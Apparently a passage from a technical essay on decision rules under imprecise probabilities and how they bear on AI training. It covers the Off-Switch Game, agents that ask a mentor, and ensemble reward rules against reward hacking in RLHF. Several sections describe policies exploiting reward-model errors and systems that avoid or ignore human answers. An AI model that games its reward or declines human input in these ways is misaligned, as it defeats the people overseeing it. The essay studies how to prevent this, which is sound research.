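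The table applies each rule to the original label example, assuming that the policy foresees its later choices and gives a single response each time. The entries for the label are calculations for this example, while Pedersen and Wheeler give the general result for E-admissibility.

| Rule | Refusing the label when t is between 0.4 and 0.9 | Can the rule ever require refusing free evidence? |
|---|---|---|
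| Expected reward, averaging all values of t equally | Forbidden | No |
| Gamma-maximin | Required | Yes |
| Gamma-maximax | Permitted | Yes |
| Hurwicz | Required if α is above 0.7, forbidden between 0.3 and 0.7, permitted below 0.3 | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Forbidden | Yes |
| Interval dominance, maximality or E-admissibility | Permitted | No |
| E-admissibility, then highest lower expectation | Required | Yes |

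If t is between 0.6 and 0.93, every rule in the table forbids refusing, because following the label earns more than 0.5 under every member of the set.

An optimistic policy can also prefer not to learn what people want. If the safe response scores 0.55, Gamma-maximax chooses it when there is no label. After a label, A's upper expectation is either 0.9 or 0.6, so the policy switches to A, which is worth only 0.5 on average. The policy would therefore give up as much as 0.05 in expected score to avoid the label.

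Under minimax regret, seeing the label is the better choice in the original example, but avoiding evidence can be better in other cases. Suppose there are three equally likely labels and three members of the credal set. Under each member, A is never correct after one particular label and is correct 75% of the time after the other two, but the bad label differs between members. Before any label, A is worth 0.5 and a safe response is worth 0.45. After any label, A is worth 0 or 0.75, depending on the member, so the maximum regret is 0.45 for choosing A and 0.30 for choosing the safe response. Minimax regret therefore selects the safe response after every label. Because that response is worth less than A is without a label, the rule favors not seeing the label.

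Pedersen and Wheeler suggest a tie-break that would make E-admissibility respect the value of evidence. Among the E-admissible options, the agent picks the one with the highest expected reward under a least informative distribution. In the label example, that distribution has t = 0.5, so the policy ignores the label and keeps 0.5. This works if the agent picks the distribution once, before the observation, and updates it afterwards, because the agent acts on a single distribution and Good's theorem applies. It can fail if the agent picks a new distribution after each observation. Suppose A is correct with probability 0.3, and either of two equally likely labels dilates this to a range from 0 to 0.6. The least informative probability is 0.5 after either label, so the policy chooses A over a safe response worth 0.4, although A is worth only 0.3 under every distribution in the set before the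 label arrives.

Pedersen and Wheeler also doubt that free evidence is always worth having. The usual arguments assume that the agent knows how it will later form beliefs and make choices, and they think there are reasonable exceptions even for agents that maximise expected reward. Neth argues that exact Bayesian updating is often computationally intractable for AI systems, and that an agent that might update badly can rationally decline evidence. These are fair objections to Good's principle as a universal rule. They do less to defend the policy in the label example, which updates correctly and still ends up with 0.45 when 0.5 was available according to every member of the set.

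### Systems that ask people

The value of learning is part of a well-known argument for AI systems that are uncertain about human preferences. In the Off-Switch Game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, a robot can act, do nothing or propose an action to a human who may reject it. Neth gives an example from Stuart Russell in which the robot considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The robot's probability distribution for the booking's value to her is uniform from −40 to 60, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks and Alice approves exactly when she would benefit, she approves 60% of the time and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

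Neth objects that the argument depends on maximising expected utility, and that imprecise probabilities remove the guarantee that a system will choose to learn our preferences. The guarantee still holds in the game as originally described. If Alice's answer is always right, asking earns the booking's value when that is positive and 0 otherwise. This is at least as good as booking or doing nothing, whatever she prefers, so a worst-case rule never ranks asking below either. The yoghurt example also assumed accurate answers, which is why every rule chose to ask when the delay did little harm. The guarantee fails in the label example because the annotator's reliability is unknown.

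When answers are unreliable, a robot may also be willing to learn from the human but not to defer, which means doing whatever the human says. Neth considers a robot that thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking outright is worth 40. With perfect answers, deferring is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, deferring is worth less than 40, and a robot that maximises expected utility books without asking. It would still be willing to hear her answer if it were free to ignore it.

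A system's uncertainty therefore doesn't determine whether it asks. In the original label example, a policy that treats all values of t as equally likely and averages over them would give up as much as 0.05 to get the label. A Gamma-maximin policy that foresees its choices would give up the same amount to avoid it, while a Gamma-maximin policy that commits to a plan would accept the label if it were free but wouldn't use it. A developer couldn't predict which of these will happen by measuring only the reward model's uncertainty.

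Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed a worst-case agent that does ask. It keeps a probability distribution over models of its environment and takes the most probable ones until they cover a chosen share, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. Because this pessimism discourages exploration, they add a mentor, who may be a human, and a separate rule for when to ask:

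- The agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities.
- It calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both were accurate.
- If that exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the next action.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event from a specified class if that event has never happened before. Both results assume that the agent's models include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and the agent generally takes too much computation to run exactly. The second result matters most where mistakes are permanent.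 *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) likewise argues for a supervisor whom the system can ask, because learning by trial and error works only if no single mistake does too much harm.

Using a different rule to decide whether to ask is not enough if the worst-case rule still chooses the response. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the mentor's choice is carried out. Suppose instead that a developer averages over t to decide whether to request a label, then uses Gamma-maximin to choose the response. Averaging favors asking, since following the label would earn 0.55. But Gamma-maximin chooses the safe response after either label, so the system asks, ignores the answer and earns 0.45, which is less than if it had never asked.

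## Should the worst case be taken for each response or for the whole policy?

Cautious choices can have a bad combined result even when no new evidence arrives. The philosopher Adam Elga shows this with two bets on the same event, here the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails. Bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Someone offers the agent bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B. The agent knows in advance about both offers and can refuse either.

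Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, lets the probability of the event range from 0.1 to 0.8. The four possible plans then have these expected values:

| Plan | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 5 | 5 |
| Accept only A | −5 | 12.5 |
| Accept only B | −7.5 | 10 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |

An agent that applies Gamma-maximin to each bet separately refuses both and gets 0, although accepting both guarantees 5. An agent with a single probability p for heads accepts A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. E-admissibility permits each refusal separately, because A is a bad bet at p = 0.8 and B is a bad bet at p = 0.1, but no single value of p justifies both.

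Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents have precise, or "sharp", probabilities, because every rule for acting on a range seems to fail:

- Permissive rules such as E-admissibility allow the agent to refuse both bets.
- The agent could bet as if p were 0.45, the midpoint of the range. It would then value a ticket that pays $100 on heads at exactly $45. If the evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, Elga sees no reason why it should support an exact price.
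- The agent could narrow its range to fit its actions, so that refusing A leaves only values of p from 0.6 to 0.8. But then someone who puts on a rain poncho would have to become more confident that it will rain.
- The agent could follow a plan, or judge whole sequences of choices. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting B has the same consequences for her whether she has just refused A or never saw it, so Elga thinks that rationality can't require it in one case and not in the other.

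Hammond (1988), in *Orderly Decision Theory*, had already raised a very similar problem for Levi's E-admissibility, in a comment on Teddy Seidenfeld's work.

### Replies to Elga

An agent using gamma-maximin accepts both bets if it looks ahead. After accepting A, it will accept B too, since that guarantees 5 and refusing B risks −5. After refusing A, it will refuse B, since 0 is better than a possible −7.5. The first choice is therefore between 5 and 0. Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness* defends the rule against Elga's objection. Elga's *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) concedes that the rule escapes the objection, but adds that an agent following it will sometimes pay to avoid information.

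In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves that an agent using Gamma-maximin never refuses both bets, whatever the range for p, if it is certain that it will choose rationally later, keep the same beliefs about the coin and remember its first choice. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance still allow both refusals under these conditions. In Chandler's example, one member of the set is certain of heads, another is certain of tails, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to accept or refuse B. Under the member certain of heads, refusing A is worth 7.5 and accepting it is worth −2.5, so the agent may refuse A. When B is offered, the agent may refuse that too, because refusing is better under the member certain of tails.

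Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects that looking ahead requires people to predict their own choices. Someone with a vague opinion about rain on a distant date might accept a bet at 45 cents on the dollar, but could just as easily have refused it. That person can't predict what they will do about B. This is a good objection to the reply as an account of people, but it is weaker for a trained policy, because a developer can measure the policy's response probabilities.

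Another reply is that a rational agent may refuse both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that an agent with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of choices. They object to rules that force an agent into a certain loss, but not to rules that permit one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on imprecise probabilities, they also argue that Elga's argument would show that no two goods are incommensurable, which seems too strong. *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* (2021) likewise permits any act that is best under some member of the set, and argues that nothing supports a stricter requirement.

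This is a reasonable defence of a person who refuses both bets. It is less useful to a developer, because a training run that picks any permitted response to each prompt could produce a policy that is not optimal under any probability function in the set.

Three philosophers instead require the choices to fit together. Sarah Moss suggests that the agent "identifies with" one member of the set at a time and rarely switches. An agent that keeps the same member for both bets will accept at least one. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, tells the agent to avoid first steps that could lead to a sequence that isn't best under any member. Refusing A could lead to refusing both, so the agent must accept A. Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, says that when members disagree about an act, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible.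 It is therefore indeterminate whether the agent may refuse either bet alone, but refusing both is definitely impermissible because every member rejects it.

Sud's rule still has trouble with Hammond's version, in which every first step could lead to a bad sequence. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, raises a problem for all three proposals. Suppose an agent faces Ellsberg's bets in quick succession, choosing between I (red) and II (blue) for one draw from the urn, then between III (red or yellow) and IV (blue or yellow) for a second draw after the first marble is put back. Many people would choose I and IV, the bets with known odds. But no single distribution produces both preferences, so an agent that uses one member of its set throughout cannot have them.

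If red and blue are equally probable, the agent is indifferent and might happen to choose I and IV. Bradley answers that a slightly larger prize on blue would make it switch to II, but people who dislike unknown odds would often stay with I. Since Ellsberg's choices are a main reason for using sets of probabilities, a rule that forbids those choices weakens the case for using sets.

Bradley adds that Gamma-maximin requires choosing I and IV, even when the agent looks ahead. That is correct if the agent judges each decision separately, but not if it adds up the winnings. If b is the share of blue marbles, II wins with probability b and III wins with probability 1 − b, so together they are worth exactly 1 whatever b is. I and IV are worth 1/3 + 2/3, which is also 1. An agent that applies Gamma-maximin to the whole plan is therefore indifferent between choosing I and IV and choosing II and III.

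### One coin or two?

Bradley points out that Elga's bets depend on the same toss, while these Ellsberg bets depend on different draws. He suggests that defenders of the three proposals could use this difference. But for expected reward, it matters more whether the bets depend on the same unknown probability. Suppose the agent accepts both of Elga's bets, and every coin's probability of heads lies between 0.1 and 0.8.

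| What the bets depend on | Expected total | Possible totals |
|---|---|---|
| One toss | 5 | 5 |
| Two tosses of one coin | 5 | −20, 5 or 30 |
| One toss each of two coins with unrelated biases | Between −12.5 and 22.5 | −20, 5 or 30 |

With two tosses of one coin, the agent could lose both bets, but the expected total is still exactly 5, because any bias that makes A worse makes B better. If each bet has its own coin, A's coin could favour heads while B's favours tails. An agent using gamma-maximin then refuses both bets, even when it evaluates the whole plan.

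### The same choice across two prompts

A policy faces the same choice when it answers different prompts. The following example is not from the literature on Elga's bets. Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and the policy can answer each with a bold response or a safe one. The bold response is very short for the first prompt and very long for the second, while the safe response is medium-length for both. Reward model r₁ is correct if people like short answers, and r₂ is correct if they like long ones.

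| | r₁ | r₂ | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold response to the first prompt | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Bold response to the second prompt | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| Safe response to either prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we take the worst case for each response, we choose the safe response on both prompts and the policy earns 0. If we take the worst case for the whole policy, we first average its rewards over the prompts under each reward model. Always giving the bold response earns (4 − 2)/2 = 1 under both models. Giving it on only one prompt earns 2 under one model and −1 under the other. Gamma-maximin therefore chooses the bold response on both prompts, and no mixture guarantees more than 1.

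In general, if ρ(x) is the frequency of prompt x and E_π(r | x) is the policy's expected reward on that prompt under r, then

Σ ρ(x) · min over r of E_π(r | x) ≤ min over r of Σ ρ(x) · E_π(r | x).

The left side can use a different reward model for each prompt, while the right side must use the same one for all of them. In the example, the left side scores the bold policy as if r₂ were right about the first prompt and r₁ about the second, which would mean that people wanted long answers exactly when they got short ones. The two sides are equal if one model is the worst on every prompt, or if the set is rectangular across prompts.

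The difference remains with a KL penalty. If the reference policy gives each response half the time and β = 1, taking the worst case for each prompt leads to a policy that is bold 12% of the time, compared with 73% when the worst case is taken for the whole policy.

Minimax regret also depends on this choice, but less strongly. Minimising regret on each prompt separately, with sampling allowed, gives the bold response two thirds of the time and earns 0.67 under both models. Minimising regret for the whole policy gives the bold response every time and earns 1.

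Taking the minimum for each response can be more pessimistic than taking it for each prompt. In the yoghurt example, an even mixture of Direct and Cautious guaranteed 5, but it scores only 2.5 if we average the two responses' lower expectations. A developer who trains on these lower expectations would therefore get Mixed, which guarantees 4.5.

### When separate worst cases are reasonable

The whole-policy method suits the example of short and long answers because the models differ on one fact, whether people like short answers, and that fact is the same for both prompts. If people do like them, the policy gains on the first prompt and loses on the second. Taking the worst case for each response unnecessarily gives up 1 point of reward to guard against a population whose taste changes between prompts.

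Separate worst cases are more reasonable when the unknown facts are unrelated, as in the bets on two coins. Suppose the first prompt asks for a proof and the second for a drug dose, and the models disagree about whether each bold answer contains a mistake. Each model rates one answer high and the other low, but the evidence doesn't rule out that both are wrong. If both are, the bold policy earns −2, and the guarantee of 1 fails because the credal set left out a real possibility.

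Even so, taking the worst case separately for each response can be far too pessimistic over many prompts. Suppose the safe response scores 0, and ten reward models each score a bold response at 1 on 90% of prompts and at −5 on the other 10%. Each model's low scores fall on prompts independently of the other models' low scores.

| | Ten models | Twenty models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts on which every model scores the bold response at 1 | 35% | 12% |
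| Guaranteed reward, worst case for each response | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Guaranteed reward, worst case for the whole policy | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The per-response method gives the bold response only when no model gives it a low score. With ten models, the whole-policy method also gives it when one model's score is low, because one low score in ten leaves the average positive. Adding more equally unreliable models would eventually make the per-response method give the safe response almost every time. The whole-policy guarantee would only fall towards 0.4, which is each model's average score for the bold response.

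These guarantees assume that the same model is right about every prompt. If a response that only one model scores low usually has a real fault, the per-response method is safer. That could well be the case during training, because optimisation finds responses that most of the models overrate.

A developer can look for shared causes of disagreement by comparing the models' scores across many similar prompts. If the same model consistently scores short answers higher than the others do, the disagreement probably reflects a general preference. If the models' order changes between prompts for no apparent reason, the disagreement more likely reflects separate errors. A real ensemble will probably contain both kinds of disagreement, so a developer might take the worst case over the whole policy for general matters such as length and tone, and over each response for possible factual mistakes.

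The whole-policy method also lets gains for some users offset losses for others. Elga's agent collects the winnings from both bets, but different people may send the two prompts. If people like short answers, everyone who sends the second prompt gets a response worth −2, and the benefit goes to those who sent the first. This seems acceptable for answers of the wrong length, but much less so for dangerous advice. A developer can give dangerous answers a much lower reward or limit the loss allowed on any one prompt.

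The guarantee depends on how often each prompt occurs. The bold policy earns at least 0 under both models only while each prompt makes up at least a third of the traffic. If the first prompt's share rises to 80% after training, the bold policy earns −0.8 under r₂, while the safe policy still earns 0.

The whole-policy method adds up rewards from different prompts, so a developer first has to remove each model's unknown offsets, for example by subtracting the safe response's reward on each prompt.

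### What the two methods cost to compute

The per-response method is easy to add to existing training code. Each of the k reward models scores a response, the lowest score becomes that response's reward, and the rest of the training stays the same. The reward for one response never depends on the policy's other responses.

The whole-policy method needs to know which model currently gives the policy its lowest average. One way to find the policy is to put a weight on each model and alternate two steps:

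- Train the policy on the weighted average of the models' rewards.
- Measure the policy's average reward under each model separately, and move some weight towards the models that give it the lowest averages.

Suppose r₁ starts with a weight of 0.9 in the two-prompt example. The weighted reward of the bold response is 3.4 on the first prompt and −1.4 on the second, so the policy gives the bold response only on the first. Its reward is 2 under r₁ and −1 under r₂, so the second step moves weight from r₁ to r₂. Once r₁'s weight falls below 2/3, the bold response has a positive weighted reward on both prompts, and the policy gives it on both. The policy's reward is then 1 under both models, and the weights stop changing.

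Taking the worst case for the whole policy needn't require more scoring than the per-response method, because only models with a positive weight have to score the responses between updates of the weights. After deployment, a system handles one prompt at a time and can't calculate a whole-policy worst case, but it can use the final weights to rank candidate responses by their weighted reward. This ranking won't reproduce a policy that needs to sample.

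For a small decision process with known transitions, a single linear program finds the exact answer. In the notation used earlier for minimax regret, where a policy with action frequencies f earns r·f, the program maximises v subject to

rᵢ·f ≥ v for every model i,

along with the usual constraints on which frequencies are possible. An ensemble of ten models adds only ten constraints, and the set of rewards doesn't have to be rectangular. If the transitions are uncertain too, this program no longer works, because the same policy produces different frequencies under different members of the set. Language models have far too many possible responses for such a program, so developers have to estimate the averages from samples.

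Those estimates can be misleading if the developer takes the minimum within each training batch. Suppose every batch contains n prompts drawn at random from the two in the example. The bold policy's true lower expectation is 1, but some batches contain more of one prompt than the other, and the minimum picks whichever model does worse on that batch. The average of these minimums is too low, especially for small batches:

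| Prompts per batch | Average minimum for the bold policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2 |
| 2 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 0.58 |
| 128 | 0.79 |

With one or two prompts per batch, training would favour the safe policy, even though the developer intended to use the worst case for the whole policy. The developer can largely remove this bias by keeping a running average for each model over many batches and taking the minimum of those averages, as long as the policy changes slowly.

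## Do cautious rules reduce reward hacking in training?

Since 2023, researchers have tested cautious rewards on language models, starting with a rule that uses the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models. They usually compare it with a rule that uses the average score and one that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, to penalise responses on which the reward models disagree. All three usually do better than a single reward model, but none eliminates reward hacking, and the best one varies with the language model.

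### An adversary who pays to change the odds

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. It starts with a probability distribution p over a response's reward r, such as one that treats the members of an ensemble as equally likely to be right. An imagined adversary may replace p with any distribution Q, but pays β · KL(Q, p) for doing so. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

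r_eff = min over Q of [ E_Q(r) + β · KL(Q, p) ].

The solution uses the same rearrangement as the formula for the optimal policy. Write C for E_p(exp(−r/β)), the average of exp(−r/β) under p. The expression in brackets then equals

β · KL(Q, p · exp(−r/β) / C) − β log C.

The first term is never negative, and the adversary can make it zero by choosing Q = p · exp(−r/β) / C, which moves weight towards low rewards. That leaves

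r_eff = −β log E_p(exp(−r/β)).

When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change p, and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches 0, changes become free, and the effective reward approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. Between these limits, expanding the formula in powers of 1/β gives

r_eff = mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …

If p is a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero, so the variance rule is exact. For other distributions, the rule is an approximation that works well when β is large.

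Gamma-maximin would let the adversary choose only weightings in a credal set. Here the adversary can choose any weighting of the ensemble's members, but the penalty is larger for weightings further from p. This avoids the sharp boundary that made credal sets seem too precise, though a developer still has to choose β.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −2. The mean score is 1.2 and the lowest is −2.

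| β | Adversary's weight on the two low-scoring models | Effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.2 | Over 99.9% | −1.68 | −5.20 |

At β = 0.2, the variance formula gives a value far below every model's score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the ensemble could produce that value. The table uses the population variance, 2.56. Dividing by nine instead of ten, as they do, gives 2.84 and lowers the last entry to −5.91. Adding the next term of the expansion doesn't reliably help. At β = 10 it corrects the approximation to 1.06, but at β = 1 it gives −1.10, which is further from the true value of −0.46 than the approximation without it.

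The variance formula can also reject a response that every reward model scores higher than the alternative. Suppose one response scores 0 under all ten models, and another scores 0.1 under nine of them and 4 under the tenth. At β = 0.2, the variance formula gives the second response −2.93, so it picks the first, which maximality would reject. The exact formula gives the second response 0.12 and picks it.

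Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of models gives poor estimates of the later terms. With five models, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%. They also warn that a single very low score can dominate the exact formula when β is small. This concern is fair, but the exact formula seems safer to me for an ensemble whose scores fall into two groups, because its value always stays within the range of the scores.

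### What this does to a reward hack

In the earlier example of reward hacking, one reward model's mistake led the optimal policy to give a rare bad response 69% of the time at β = 0.2. The next table replaces that reward model with ten, some of which correctly score the bad response at −2.

| Models that make the mistake | Bad responses if we use the mean | Bad responses if we use the effective reward |
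|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 4% | Almost none |
| 9 of 10 | 23% | Almost none |
| 10 of 10 | 69% | 69% |

One model's low score is enough for the cautious rule to discourage a bad response, but the rule doesn't help if all ten models make the same mistake. The rule can also discourage good responses, which the table doesn't show. If the rare response were excellent and one model wrongly gave it −2, the policy would almost never learn to give it.

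Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty, though they say the two need not match. With a shared β, letting the policy move further from the reference also makes the reward more cautious. This is sensible, because a policy that moves further is likely to find more errors in the reward models. But the right amount of caution also depends on how wrong those models are, which the KL coefficient doesn't measure.

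The formula has an optimistic version, β log E_p(exp(r/β)), which adds a bonus for disagreement. It gives 1.78 for the ten models at β = 1, well above the mean. Hahami and colleagues derive it by treating exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is "optimal" and averaging over the possible rewards. So the caution in the original formula comes from assuming an adversary, and putting a distribution over rewards doesn't by itself make a policy cautious.

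This adversary can also choose a different Q for every response, so the formula has the same weakness as taking the minimum for each response. In the example with short and long answers, the bold response earned 4 under one model and −2 under the other. If the models are equally likely, its effective reward is negative unless β is above about 4.2, even though giving the bold response on both prompts earns 1 under both models. An adversary who had to choose one Q for all prompts could not reduce that policy's reward below 1 at any β. The formula also needs scores measured against a reference, because an arbitrary offset in one model's scores would change the result.

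### What the theorems guarantee

The results of Hahami and colleagues are purely theoretical. They show how to combine uncertain rewards once p is known, but they can't establish that a real ensemble's spread matches its errors.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, argue informally for using the lowest score. They say the policy cannot exploit the other members' mistakes as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. If every response has such a member, not necessarily the same one, the policy's true expected reward is at least as high as its score. But the condition fails whenever the whole ensemble overrates a response, and optimisation pushes the policy towards such responses.

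Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, prove a more precise result for best-of-N selection. In this method a language model generates N candidate responses and a reward model picks one, so nobody needs to retrain the policy. The usual choice is the candidate with the highest estimated reward. Liu and colleagues instead choose the one with the highest lower confidence bound, which is

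estimated reward − q · (standard error of the estimate),

where q sets the confidence level. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. Under that assumption, the lower bound equals the smallest reward that the response gets under any weights in an ellipsoid around the best estimate. This makes their method an instance of Gamma-maximin, with the ellipsoid as the set of reward functions.

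The expected shortfall from the best candidate provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the guaranteed shortfall therefore takes four times as many comparisons. The bound depends on how well the comparisons cover the best responses, and poor coverage of bad responses doesn't weaken it.

Their model also addresses a problem with minimax regret, which is that hasty annotators produce smaller learned rewards. It multiplies each reward difference by a number that depends on the annotator's background, and learns this number along with the rewards. In data from 1,500 annotators, people who were somewhat familiar with language models chose more consistently than the comparison group, while those unsure whether they had used one directly chose less consistently.

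The theorem addresses the risk of having too few votes. It offers no protection if the features cannot distinguish a good answer from one that only looks good, because the true reward is then outside the set.

### The first experiments on language models

Coste and colleagues tested the three ensemble rules in 2023. Having people grade every response would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters to label the training comparisons and grade the final responses. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. The main ensemble consisted of five reward models with 44 million parameters each, trained on the same data and differing only in their random seeds. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

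The first experiments used best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 candidates per prompt. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model when the labels were correct, and by up to about 75% when a quarter were wrong. As the number of candidates grew, the gold score did not fall with the lowest score or the variance penalty, but it eventually fell with the mean when the labels were noisy.

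Reward hacking was harder to prevent in training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Without a KL penalty, both cautious rules reduced the decline in the gold score but didn't stop it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped the decline with little loss in performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

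Caution therefore helped in these experiments by letting the policy move further from its starting point safely. Ensembles still helped with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters and with different amounts of training data, so they were not just a substitute for a better reward model.

Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which favours ensembles. Real annotators also make systematic errors. If most of them prefer long answers regardless of quality, five reward models trained on their labels will all overrate length.

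### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such errors later in 2023. They compared ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning with ensembles whose members also came from separate pretraining runs. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ones did best. But even these did not prevent some forms of reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors.

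This is a practical example of the case in the last row of the ten-model table. Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every model's error has the same variance and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging five models removes 40% of the error variance, and averaging a million removes only 50%. Taking the lowest score doesn't remove the shared part of the error either, since that part shifts every score in the same direction.

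Shared errors also make an ensemble's disagreement a poor guide to where it is wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving used an ensemble's uncertainty to decide which comparisons people should label next. This worked no better than choosing at random. A developer who plans to collect more votes wherever the range is widest should first check that the range predicts errors.

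Hahami and colleagues note a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that the cautious rule of taking the lowest score sometimes does worse than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are strongly correlated. They attribute this to the minimum discarding every score but one. If the models share most of their errors, the remaining differences between their scores may be largely noise, and which score is lowest then depends largely on that noise.

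### Training results from 2025 and 2026

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They used PPO to train four language models, with seven or eight billion parameters, with several kinds of reward model. Their own reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short description and learns to keep only the information that helps predict people's preferences. GPT-4 compared responses from models trained with each ensemble rule to responses from models trained with InfoRM.

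The table shows each alternative's win rate against InfoRM on prompts about helpfulness, counting a tie as half a win.

| Language model | Single reward model | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28% | 33% | 37% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 42% | 43% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 44% | 36% | 37% |

Every ensemble rule did better than the single reward model. Using the ensemble's lowest score worked best for both Llama models, while using the mean worked best for Mistral and Qwen. The same pattern appeared on three other sets of prompts, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. However, all four sets tested the same trained policies, so they aren't independent evidence about the rules.

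These results don't support generally preferring the cautious rules to the mean. They also suggest that the choice between an ensemble and a single reward model with a KL penalty depends on whether the developer cares more about avoiding harm or about being helpful. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the single model with the penalty scored 47% to 54% against InfoRM, while no ensemble scored more than 41%. On the helpfulness prompts, the single model scored 19% to 26%, below every ensemble.

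Miao and colleagues then added a form of caution that doesn't need an ensemble. They noticed that responses which GPT-4 identified as reward hacking had unusual descriptions inside InfoRM, far from those of the starting policy's responses. Their method subtracts a penalty for this distance:

r(y) − γ · distance(y).

The distance accounts for how much the starting policy's responses normally vary in each direction, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty resembles the credal sets that widen where there is little evidence nearby, but it depends on distance from the starting policy's responses instead of from the labelled comparisons. Miao and colleagues prove that, with linear rewards, their penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning.

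Both policies use InfoRM but only one has the penalty, so comparing them isolates the effect of this caution. For Llama 2, the penalty brought a small improvement in helpfulness, with the penalised policy winning 28% of comparisons, losing 24% and tying the rest. The improvement was larger on the harmfulness prompts, where the penalised policy won 39% and lost 16%.

Most of InfoRM's advantage over the ensembles came from the reward model itself, before any penalty. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, also improve the reward model instead of the decision rule. They build each reward from a small number of non-negative factors, and training discourages the model from using factors that don't consistently predict preferences. They use a single probability distribution over these factors, without a credal set or a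 worst-case rule, and report that the method substantially reduces reward hacking. A developer with a limited budget might therefore gain more from one better reward model than from a cautious combination of several ordinary ones.

### Choosing cautiously from many candidates

Liu and colleagues tested their lower confidence bound on real responses. They used 80% of 42,306 comparisons to train a reward model and the rest to choose its training settings. The features came from a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Another language model wrote 128 responses to each of 805 prompts. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores correlate strongly with human preferences, graded the chosen responses.

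| Candidates per prompt | Gold score, highest estimated reward | Gold score, highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The cautious choice was better every time, by 0.7% to 2.2%. Liu and colleagues also added the lower bound to three existing variants of best-of-N, such as one that penalises distance from the reference policy. Including these, the cautious choice was better in 17 of 20 comparisons.

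The gold score fell under both cautious and ordinary selection once there were more than 40 candidates. Cautious selection from 128 candidates did slightly worse than ordinary selection from 20. Limiting the number of candidates mattered far more than using the lower bound.

This doesn't contradict their theorem, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. The gold model's scores may not have that form. As the number of candidates grows, the selected response is more likely to be one that the features misrepresent, and a confidence bound based on the number of votes doesn't account for that. The bound also applies to each response's own reward rather than its advantage over a reference, so it may penalise some uncertainty that doesn't affect the choice.

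Coste and colleagues saw no such decline when they used cautious rules with 12,500 candidates. The gold model that graded their results had also labelled all the training comparisons, whereas Liu and colleagues trained on people's ratings and graded with a separate model. Liu and colleagues' design seems closer to real use, where the people who judge a system are rarely the ones who labelled its training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also applies pessimism to best-of-N selection, which suggests researchers still consider the problem unsolved.

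### Small tests with actual credal sets

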